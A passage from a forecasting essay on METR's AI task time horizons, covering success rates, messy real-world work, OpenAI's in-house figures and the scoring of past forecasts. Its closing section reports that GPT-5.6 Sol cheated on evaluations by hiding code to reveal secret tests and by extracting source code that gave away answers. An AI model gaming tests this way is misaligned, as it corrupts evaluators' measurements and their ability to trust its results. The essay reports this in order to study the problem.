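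Giving a failed task to a different model may work better, but different models have trouble with many of the same tasks. After adjusting for task length, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between how well two models did on the same tasks.

Retries can make the accepted work less reliable. Suppose the check misses one failure in ten. With a single attempt at each of GPT-5's tasks, 91% of the results that pass the check are correct. With up to four attempts, the share falls to 81%, because each retry of a task the agent can't do is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. The user receives correct results for 62% of tasks instead of 50%, but also receives almost three times as many wrong results.

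A better check is therefore often worth more than extra attempts. If an agent succeeds half the time and makes one attempt, the check has to catch 99% of failures for 99% of accepted results to be correct. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the check still has to catch 96% of failures.

### What to write into a checkpoint

A checkpoint should use the 50% horizon from single attempts as its main number and record the 80% horizon beside it. It should leave out 99%. Using 80% alone wouldn't separate fast and slow forecasts any sooner, because with a constant slope both paths shrink by the same factor:

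| Date | 80% horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 80% horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 31 hours | 16 hours |
| November 2027 | 81 hours | 26 hours |
| June 2028 | 310 hours | 53 hours |
| November 2028 | 820 hours | 87 hours |

These values start from 8 hours in November 2026, a figure that is converted rather than measured. The ratio of 10 in METR's published figures for Opus 4.6 would make it 4 hours, so an 80% horizon that METR has measured on TH2 should replace the converted figure.

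The 80% horizon is most useful when the suite has too few long tasks to measure the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but the 80% horizon of about three hours was well within the range of the tasks. If the same thing happens to TH2, a forecaster can still use the result by comparing the 80% horizon with the table.

With both numbers, forecasters are also less likely to mistake a flatter curve for slower progress. If the 50% horizon reached 400 hours in November 2027 and was 10 times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 40 hours, closer to the slow path than to the fast one. Forecasters should then use the 50% result to decide which doubling time was right, and the 80% result to limit their conclusions about work that is expensive to check.

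## Allowing for messy work

METR measures its horizons, at every success rate, on tasks with clear instructions and, nearly always, a program that scores the answer. Office work is messier. The goal may be vague, other people want input, conditions change partway through, and it can take months to find out whether the result was good. A forecaster who uses METR's chart to date AGI therefore has to discount the horizons for messiness. Whether that discount stays the same as models improve matters more than its size.

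### Sixteen ways for a task to be messy

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which excludes most work whose quality depends on judgment. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. Few penalize a single mistake, partly to limit the cost of timing people. The environment mostly stays the same until the agent acts.

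They broke these differences down into 16 messiness factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. They gave every task of a minute or longer one point for each factor it had. The average was 3.2 points, and no task had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau. The test could detect only large differences in trend, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. The suite also had no tasks that scored nine or more points for messiness, so it provides no evidence about them.

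A second check used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from public software projects, and people's estimates of how long each fix takes. The horizon grew exponentially there too. Its doubling time was even shorter, possibly because the estimates were too low for the easier fixes.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws a much harsher conclusion from the same paper. No model passed more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are the most like real work. But the figure only covers models up to early 2025, when the best 50% horizon was about 50 minutes, and the horizon has grown almost 50-fold since. A success rate over half a suite also mixes tasks of very different lengths, so it can't replace a horizon. Still, Witkin is right that readers couldn't tell from the headline number how much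 worse the models did on messy tasks.

Witkin's more serious argument is that the errors in METR's human times grow with task length, so they don't cancel out of the trend. METR's testers often worked outside their specialty, and a specialist would probably save more time on a long task than on a short one. The true doubling time would then be longer than METR estimates.

Some of the other evidence in Witkin's article points the other way. When METR watched recordings of 50 attempts, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That inflates the measured length of short tasks. If it inflates long tasks less, true growth has been faster than the chart shows, though nobody knows whether this error is larger than the opposite one.

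Witkin also estimates that almost two-thirds of the tasks in HCAST, the part of METR's suite with tasks lasting from about a minute to 30 hours, were at some risk of having appeared, or having had their solutions appear, in models' training data. Barry's later comparison of public and private tasks suggests that this had a limited effect on most models' results, although Opus 4.6 was a large exception.

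METR did not comment before the article appeared. It came closest to replying in its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, where it defended the timing method but conceded that the tasks leave out much of real work. A reader who responded to Witkin made the fair point that critics of the chart should predict where the trend will fail. In its July 2025 study, METR had already found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software.

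### When people check the work

A program that scores code usually runs a set of tests. Code can pass them and still be unacceptable to any project because it is badly organized, has no documentation or breaks a convention the tests don't cover.

METR measured how often this happens in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that reviewers examined was ready to use as is. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed, on tasks that took people 1.3 hours on average. So the passing attempts saved considerable labor, even though a strict reviewer would have failed all of them.

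In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some good human work. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not interpret the result as a basic limit on what agents can do.

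The effect on a horizon can be large, and it depends on whether reviewers reject long work more often than short work. If they reject 40% of passing work at every length, the agent must pass the tests on 83% of tasks to get half of its work accepted. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, that makes the 50% horizon 6.4 times shorter. If they reject half of passing work at every length, the agent must pass the tests on every task, and there is no 50% horizon.

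The rejection rate is probably lower for very short fixes, because there is less to get wrong. It should also fall as models learn what maintainers want. Models can be trained on maintainers' comments, though this is slower and more expensive than training on a set of tests.

### Tasks only a person can score

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so models should be weakest on tasks that no program can check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes that pattern in the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code faster. They were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.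 METR's evidence included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to work out how to mimic sunlight.

For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks whose results people have to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, the model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR researchers score the design. In the other, the model scores philosophical arguments.

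METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The most likely explanation is that a design can be competent but still not be one METR would spend money on.

Models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. METR had used a similar task, a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated, as one of five in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 before the model's release (METR, 2026). METR wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Conceptual arguments are relevant because researchers choose between directions long before an experiment can show who was right.

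The rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is real progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it because the verdicts aren't numerical. METR's 50% horizon grew roughly eightfold over about the same year, from 5 hours to 40, but the verdicts don't show whether judgment improved at a comparable rate. Faisal reports that METR cautions it has too few judgment tasks to forecast the pace of improvement with any confidence. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the weaknesses of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short.

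### What OpenAI's researchers see

AI companies can measure how agents do on the jobs their own staff give them, which METR can't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

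On METR's tasks, the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If success falls with task length at the usual rate, they should complete a three-hour task about 90% of the time. At OpenAI, they failed such tasks more than half the time. OpenAI itself says that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

The agents can be useful even with a success rate of 46%. Some OpenAI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen, which suggests that the successes are worth more than the failures cost. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can do some multi-day tasks and still fail at half of the three-hour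 ones. Whether a task is well defined may matter more than how long it takes.

### Turning 23% and 46% into a doubling time

The two percentages also give a rough growth rate. The calculation here is not OpenAI's, and its slope comes from METR's tasks.

The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which raised the log-odds of success by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16. If each doubling of the 50% horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds at a fixed task length, the horizon doubled 1.75 times in seven months, or about once every four months. If we take 2.8 hours as the middle of the two-to-four-hour band, the horizon grew from about 42 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes.

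The time horizon on messy work is 17 times shorter than METR's 40 hours, but its doubling time is close to METR's 3.6 months, so messy work does not seem to be falling much further behind in relative terms.

It depends heavily on the slope, however:

| Slope per doubling of task length | Doublings, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 months |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 months |
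| 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.0 months |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 8.0 months |

When success depends strongly on task length (a steep slope), a small extension of the horizon is enough to explain the rise in success, but a flat slope requires a large one. Fithian recommends reading any horizon together with a plot of success against task length, and such a plot is even more necessary for OpenAI's data than for METR's. Messy tasks probably have a flatter slope than clean ones, because so much besides length affects success.

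Part of the rise could also come from a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose researchers learned what agents are good at and shifted a tenth of their requests from work like inference code, where agents succeed 25% of the time, to work like monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time. The overall success rate would rise by 5.4 points with no improvement in the models. Subtracting those points leaves a rise from 23% to about 41%, and the doubling time becomes five months. In an extreme case, a shift from only inference code to a mix with 39% monitoring would by itself raise the rate from 25% to 46%.

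The mix of tasks could equally have become harder. OpenAI reported in its September post that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If the tasks in the two-to-four-hour band became harder by the equivalent of half a doubling in length, the horizon doubled about every three months. OpenAI is well placed to settle this by running a fixed set of past requests on each new model.

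Mertens and colleagues (2026) show in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* how misleading a horizon can be when the slope is very flat. They asked workers to rate AI output on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. From over 17,000 ratings, they estimate that models did minimally acceptable work on about 50% of three-to-four-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success fell only gently as tasks got longer. They describe AI as improving at almost everything at once, like a rising tide, rather than suddenly mastering one length of task after another, like a series of crashing waves.

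The log-odds of success rose by 0.62 over those 15 months. That equals one doubling of the horizon at METR's slope, but more than six at a slope of 0.1. Because the same ratings are consistent with both a horizon that barely moved and one that grew faster than METR's, the success rate is the better measure to track. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate it to 80 to 95% on most text tasks by 2029, with near-perfect results taking several more years.

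Their starting level is also surprising, because METR's horizons for early-2024 models were under 15 minutes. Real work isn't always harder for AI than METR's tasks. Much of it is ordinary writing, and "minimally acceptable" is an easier standard than passing a test suite.

### Naam's gap

Naam makes the best-known case that the gap between benchmarks and real work is huge and growing. He uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80%-success horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI after an adjustment. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same companies' models are 41 and 33 times higher, and the AI 2027 scenario's curve is more than 110 times higher than his figures for both.

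Comparing the companies with the whole frontier gives larger ratios. Naam's frontier estimate of 26.7 hours is 177 times Google's figure and 133 times OpenAI's. A ratio of 133 implies 12 minutes for OpenAI, so this comparison seems to use its unadjusted figure. Naam concludes that forecasters who relied on benchmarks because they had nothing better should now update.

One of the three objections he lists is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he uses to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured, may be the wrong index. The objection holds for the largest ratios. Using the 8 hours implied by METR's November result instead of 26.7 hours would reduce the ratios of 133 and 177 to 40 and 53. The objection has little effect on the ratios of 33 and 41, which already imply benchmark horizons of about six to nine hours.

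The ratios of 33 and 41 hold even if, as some object, Anthropic is far ahead and data from OpenAI and Google understate the frontier, because they compare each company's models with estimates for those same models. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace, and hardly anyone thinks Anthropic is that far ahead. Anthropic's internal data could still show a smaller gap, and Naam reasonably complains that the company has published much less than OpenAI.

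A better objection is that some of what researchers ask an agent to do may be impossible, because the data is missing, the idea doesn't work, or the request makes no sense. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that people had completed every task in their original suite at least once. If 15% of real requests are impossible for anyone, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. At a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is then a fifth as long as it would be without the impossible tasks, while its 50% horizon is two-thirds as long. If 20% are impossible, no system has an 80% horizon, however capable it is.

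An 80% horizon on real requests depends partly on whether the requests can be done at all. A human researcher given the same requests would also fail at some of them, so the fair comparison is with that person's success rate. If impossible requests explain part of the gap, better models won't close that part, but that part also wouldn't count against their ability to replace the researcher.

Whom the human times come from may matter more than any of these objections. METR times people who have never seen the project. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tasks take its researchers two to four hours, and those researchers know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes corresponds to 12 to 42 hours of an outsider's time, the top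 of which is close to METR's 40 hours. Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would become between 80 minutes and about five hours, compared with METR's implied 8 hours.

The ratio comes from a handful of small fixes, so it may not hold for AI research. The gap is still real for an employer, who compares an agent with the people who already work there, and the lower figure is the right one for that comparison. But much of what looks like messiness could be missing background knowledge, which agents may gain when companies give them better records and longer memories.

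### Why the 50% and 80% readings disagree

Naam finds slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon, which seems to conflict with the 50% calculation above, where growth is close to METR's. The two cover different periods and use different methods, but their results would be compatible even if they came from the same data.

If the slope at OpenAI was 0.6 in March, the 50% horizon was then 42 minutes and the 80% horizon 8.5 minutes. In October, the reported success rate was 46% on tasks of about 2.8 hours, and Naam's 80% horizon was 16 minutes. A curve through both October points has a slope of 0.45 and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled every 4.2 months between March and October, and the 80% horizon every 7.6 months.

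One would expect a flatter curve in October if agents had begun to succeed at some hard tasks but still failed a persistent share of easy ones, because a request was impossible or they misunderstood it. The 50% reading is more useful for judging whether agents can do difficult research, and the 80% reading is more useful to a manager deciding whether to stop checking the agents' work.

The widening gap that Naam reports also depends on the extrapolated benchmark curve used for comparison. According to Faisal, Naam found that the gap has roughly tripled since June. At METR's recent pace, the benchmark horizon grows about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap with METR's chart would have grown only that much between June and October even if OpenAI's 80% horizon had not moved. For the gap to triple while OpenAI's horizon was growing, the extrapolated curve must have risen faster than METR's measurements.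 Some of the widening therefore comes from an error in the extrapolation and doesn't show that real work is falling behind.

### A constant discount or a growing one

Let D be the horizon on METR's tasks divided by the horizon on the messier work a forecaster cares about, and let d be the horizon's doubling time in months. If D is constant, the horizon on messy work trails the one on METR's tasks by a fixed d · log2(D) months. For OpenAI's 17-fold gap at 50% success, the delay is about 15 months at the recent pace and 29 months at the long-run pace. Both delays are short compared with the roughly 20 years between the two camps.

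If D grows, the real horizon has its own, longer doubling time, and no fixed delay can convert one into the other. Starting from 2 hours 20 minutes in late 2026, the table compares a constant discount with one that grows because messy work doubles every 7 months while METR's horizon doubles every 3.6:

| Date | METR's 50% horizon | In-house horizon, constant discount | In-house horizon, growing discount |
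|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 154 hours | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| November 2027 | 400 hours | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| June 2028 | 1,550 hours | 91 hours | 15 hours |
| November 2028 | 4,060 hours | 240 hours | 25 hours |

With the growing discount, D reaches about 160 by November 2028. Every checkpoint on METR's chart could match the fast path exactly while OpenAI's agents still had a horizon of three working days on OpenAI's own research. They would reach a work month in September 2028 if the discount were constant, but not until mid-2030 if it grew. A forecaster who doesn't know which discount applies can't infer much about AGI from the first column alone.

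The similar growth on messier and cleaner tasks in the 2025 paper supports the constant discount, as does the four-month doubling time from OpenAI's 50% figures. The steady doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also supports it, although it comes from METR's own tasks and may not hold for messier ones. Naam's 80% readings count against a constant discount, as does Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration it measured may not extend to work that is harder to verify. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, clean tasks gained most from it, and the 2025 paper was too early to detect a gap that opened afterwards.

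On balance, a roughly constant discount is the better assumption for research engineering, where OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. It is a much weaker assumption for judgment tasks, because nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at them. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires both kinds of work in every desk job, so the arrival date would depend on whichever kind AI improves at more slowly.

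OpenAI's figure can serve as a separate checkpoint. From a starting point of 46% in October 2026, and with the slope held at 0.6, agents should complete about 86% of two-to-four-hour tasks by October 2027 if the in-house horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 70% if it doubles every 7 months, and 59% if it doubles every 14. A result of 70% alongside a METR horizon near 400 hours would be good evidence of a growing discount, if OpenAI also reported how the mix of tasks had changed and what share of the tasks its own researchers could have finished.

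## How earlier checkpoints turned out

Several forecasters made numerical predictions of the task horizon before METR reported one of 40 hours in November 2026. Scoring those predictions is the best test so far of whether horizon checkpoints work and whether people revise their forecasts sensibly after a surprise. The sample is small, and the errors aren't independent because most of the forecasters were extrapolating from the same chart.

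### Ryan Greenblatt and GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought that more reinforcement learning might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 then came out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on 20 August he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

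GPT-5 didn't prove him wrong, because he had treated eight hours as a serious possibility, not as his central forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 reached eight hours in February 2026, only six months after the date he had considered. His next forecast, which is easier to score, was that the horizon would double about every 170 days for two years and reach two work weeks around the start of 2028. At that pace, starting from GPT-5's result, the horizon would be 15.5 hours on 20 November 2026. METR's 40 hours is 2.6 times as long, and his forecast puts it in July 2027.

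So he moved toward later dates shortly before growth outran his new forecast. The revision was reasonable given what he knew. He had measured a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, but suspected that o3 had caused a one-time bump and that growth since then was closer to the old rate. One reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. In hindsight, the 135-day doubling time was the better guide. Extrapolating at that rate from the 3 hours 34 minutes that GPT-5 later got on METR's TH1.1 suite gives almost exactly 40 hours in November 2026, though a match that close is partly luck.

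Another of Greenblatt's forecasts is still unresolved. He gave a 25% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of one work month by the start of 2028, and calculated that the horizon would have to double every 96 days to get there. Starting from the 8 hours implied by November's result, it would now have to double every 93 days. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), it would reach one work month in mid-March 2028. If the 80% horizon is really 4 hours, it would do so in July.

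### The curve in AI 2027

GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes also looked like evidence against the AI 2027 scenario, whose published curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. One of the scenario's forecasters replied in the forum discussion that the curve was a simplified version of their model, apologized for that, and agreed that it was reasonable to judge them by it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, explain that AI 2027's published graph contained an error. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published line, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model behind the scenario. The forecast was therefore about 50% too fast by the first measure and almost exactly right by the second.

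Outsiders can only judge the forecast by its published curve, which rose too fast. The curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours nine months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. METR's results of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 and an implied 8 hours in November suggest that the horizon passed four hours around July 2026, about fifteen months after publication.

The seven-month trend would have given a worse forecast than AI 2027's curve. The best 80% horizon in April 2025 was about 20 minutes, and doubling every seven months would have brought it to four hours in May 2027, about ten months late. AI 2027's curve was about six months early.

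### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The top model then was Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. On the long-run trend, the best horizon would have reached a little under 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent pace was real.

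METR's November figure is at her 80th percentile, an ordinary miss that a well-calibrated forecaster should have one time in five. But the percentile depends on how many hours "about a work week" means. Assuming that her forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result is near her 68th percentile if the phrase means 32 hours and near her 89th if it means 50.

By 5 March she considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She warned against taking that number literally, but the model had also at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Elsewhere, agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

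That guess now looks too high. January's median was 0.7 doublings below the November figure, and March's guess was at least 1.3 doublings above it. If the horizon keeps growing at the recent pace, it will be about 52 hours on 31 December, and the two errors will be roughly equal. Most of the overshoot came from the starting value, not the growth rate. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes about three doublings, which is close to the recent pace. Barry's correction puts Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes, and the same growth from there gives 64 hours in December.

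Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, polled colleagues on the same question in late 2025, when the longest horizon on METR's chart was 2 hours 42 minutes. Ten or twelve people answered each part, and about half of them were technical researchers. On average they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, provided METR reported a comparable number. They gave only around a 60% chance that METR would report one, because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

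The METR staff's answers imply a median of about 22 hours, which struck some readers as far above the trend. From o3 to the latest model, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would have reached only about 10 hours. The staff's median was still too low. Forty hours is at roughly the 81st percentile of their implied forecast, almost the same as in Cotra's. She also works at METR, so their agreement isn't much extra evidence.

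A common way to score probabilities is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. At 40 hours both thresholds are passed, so the staff score 0.10 on the 16-hour question and 0.50 on the 32-hour one. Their average is 0.30, which is worse than always answering 50%. If the unrounded figure were 31 hours, the second score would drop to 0.08 and the average to 0.09, which is quite good. The poll's score therefore depends on rounding that METR's readers can't undo.

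METR's staff also help produce the number they were forecasting. Jurkovic, for example, contributed to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The result was higher than the staff expected, so there is no sign that they steered it toward their forecast. Still, an outside judge would be better for questions that depend on how METR scores a run.

### What the change of suite does to the scores

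All of these forecasters had METR's older suites in mind, but the result came from TH2. They had some warning, because when METR (2026) released TH1.1 in January, it noted that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks and that it was working on harder ones.

TH2 might give longer horizons than the older suites would for the same models. The table shows how much longer TH2's horizons would have to be for each forecast to be exactly right, or for a threshold to be only just reached.

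| Forecast | Horizon | Inflation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, doubling every 170 days | 15.5 hours | 2.6 times |
| METR staff, lower threshold | 16 hours | 2.5 times |
| METR staff, implied median | 22 hours | 1.8 times |
| Cotra, January median | 24 hours | 1.7 times |
| METR staff, upper threshold | 32 hours | 1.25 times |

The previous change of task suite multiplied GPT-5's horizon by 1.55 but Opus 4.5's by only 1.1. Another change of that size could account for most of Cotra's error and reverse the answer to the 32-hour question. It couldn't bring the horizon below 16 hours, and it wouldn't make a forecast of 170-day doublings from GPT-5's original score correct. But starting from GPT-5's TH1.1 score, the same doubling time gives a forecast of 24 hours, so part of Greenblatt's error may also come from the tasks.

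The best way to settle this is to compare strong models' results on both suites, as METR did when it introduced TH1.1. Without that comparison, it seems fair to say that the horizon grew faster than these forecasters expected, but it is unclear whether it grew slightly faster or much faster.

A related forecast was too low even though the tasks stayed the same. *Think Fast*, a study using data up to April 2026, measured the time horizon of models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought, or CoT). Its median prediction was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a rerun of the same tasks on GPT-6 Astra, with a likely horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model passed nearly every task, but even the bottom of the widest range given,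 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. This makes it less likely that changes in tasks fully explain the misses on METR's chart, although answering without written reasoning is a different skill from working for hours as an agent.

### What generalists predicted

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. November's 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 8 hours at the usual ratio between the two, or 4 hours if the ratio is as large as it was for Opus 4.6. The forecast was too low in either case, though only trivially if the horizon is 4 hours.

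The growth rates behind these answers are more informative than the miss, because they show that the superforecasters expected a marked slowdown after 2026. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February. Growth from there to 3.5 hours in December means doubling about every six and a half months, close to the long-run pace. The same superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies doubling every 10 months after 2026 if they meant the start of that year, or every 20 if they meant the end. The median expert's date of 2030 implies even slower growth. At the usual ratio, the eight-hour horizon had arrived by November 2026.

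Their miss on software tasks suggests that they underestimated how long fast growth would last on such tasks. But it is only one miss, and they answered before most of the year's evidence was available, so it doesn't show that their AGI dates are wrong.

Forecasts of other benchmarks have erred in the opposite direction. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, to reach 88% by the end of that year, but it reached 81%. AI 2027 had predicted 85% by the middle of the year, when the best score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also report that the survey's respondents guessed only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. AI therefore looked behind schedule on SWE-bench but ahead of schedule on revenue. SWE-bench was a poor choice for detecting fast growth because scores were already near the top of the scale,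 where even a large improvement in ability adds only a few points.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026, and the time horizon became less important in them. Its members had moved their forecasts later during 2025. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2033 in July to 2035 in November.

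The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the group's forecasts for an automated coder earlier. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason given was task horizons. The group switched to TH1.1, added newly measured models and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. It called the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws.

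Part of Kokotajlo's revision came from lowering the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, which would be a third of the whole revision. He therefore reacted to the same model twice, once through its effect on the trend and once by lowering the requirement. This could be right, since Opus 4.6 may have been more useful than its horizon suggested, but the lower requirement can't be checked against METR's results.

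Others thought the group's model relied too heavily on the horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Project's 33, and argues that the larger model depends too much on a single assumption about whether each doubling gets easier. By August the AI Futures Project had come to a similar view. It added two other ways of setting the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. It gave the most weight to the speed-up, but its forecasts barely changed.

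The large move came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

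Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then made several simple extrapolations from measures such as AI's skill at choosing research directions and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Most of these pointed to the second half of 2027, and one to mid-2028. None of them extrapolated the time horizon.

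METR's horizon result came out ten days later, and on its own it would have given Kokotajlo and Lifland little reason to change their April dates. Applied to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the doubling times they assumed in April give 57 hours in November for Kokotajlo and 48 for Lifland. Applied to Barry's adjusted figure for the same model, they give 36 and 31. The measured 40 hours falls between the two pairs. The revision therefore depends almost entirely on how far METR's assessment of one company can be trusted.

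There are reasons to be careful with it. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. The low end of METR's own range for the speed-up was 1.3. The dates also get later if AI was already making progress 1.2 times as fast in May, because the speed-up would then have grown more gradually than the model usually assumes. As recently as February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded AI's contribution to software research as behind AI 2027's schedule, whereas METR's November estimate put it five months ahead.

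### How to write a checkpoint that resolves

Cotra's January forecast is easy to score because it has a date, a success rate and three percentiles. The claim "Eight hours might be possible by August" is much harder to score, as is a curve that forecasters later say they drew wrongly. A checkpoint should therefore state a number and the forecaster's probability that it will be passed. If the number comes from a model, the forecaster should also publish the formula.

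A checkpoint should also name the task suite and the version of the analysis, because the correction that METR (2026) explained in March lowered recent horizons although the models and tasks hadn't changed. If METR replaces the suite, the threshold should be scaled by the ratio between strong models' results on the two suites. That ratio should be calculated from several models, because the last change affected GPT-5 much more than Opus 4.5.

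How cheating is handled can alone decide whether a checkpoint is met. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. If this had been METR's last result of 2026, the staff's 16- and 32-hour questions would both have resolved no with the cheating runs scored as failures and yes with them excluded. METR also says that the prompts used in a test can affect how often a model cheats, so the checkpoint should specify METR's standard setup as well as how to handle cheating.

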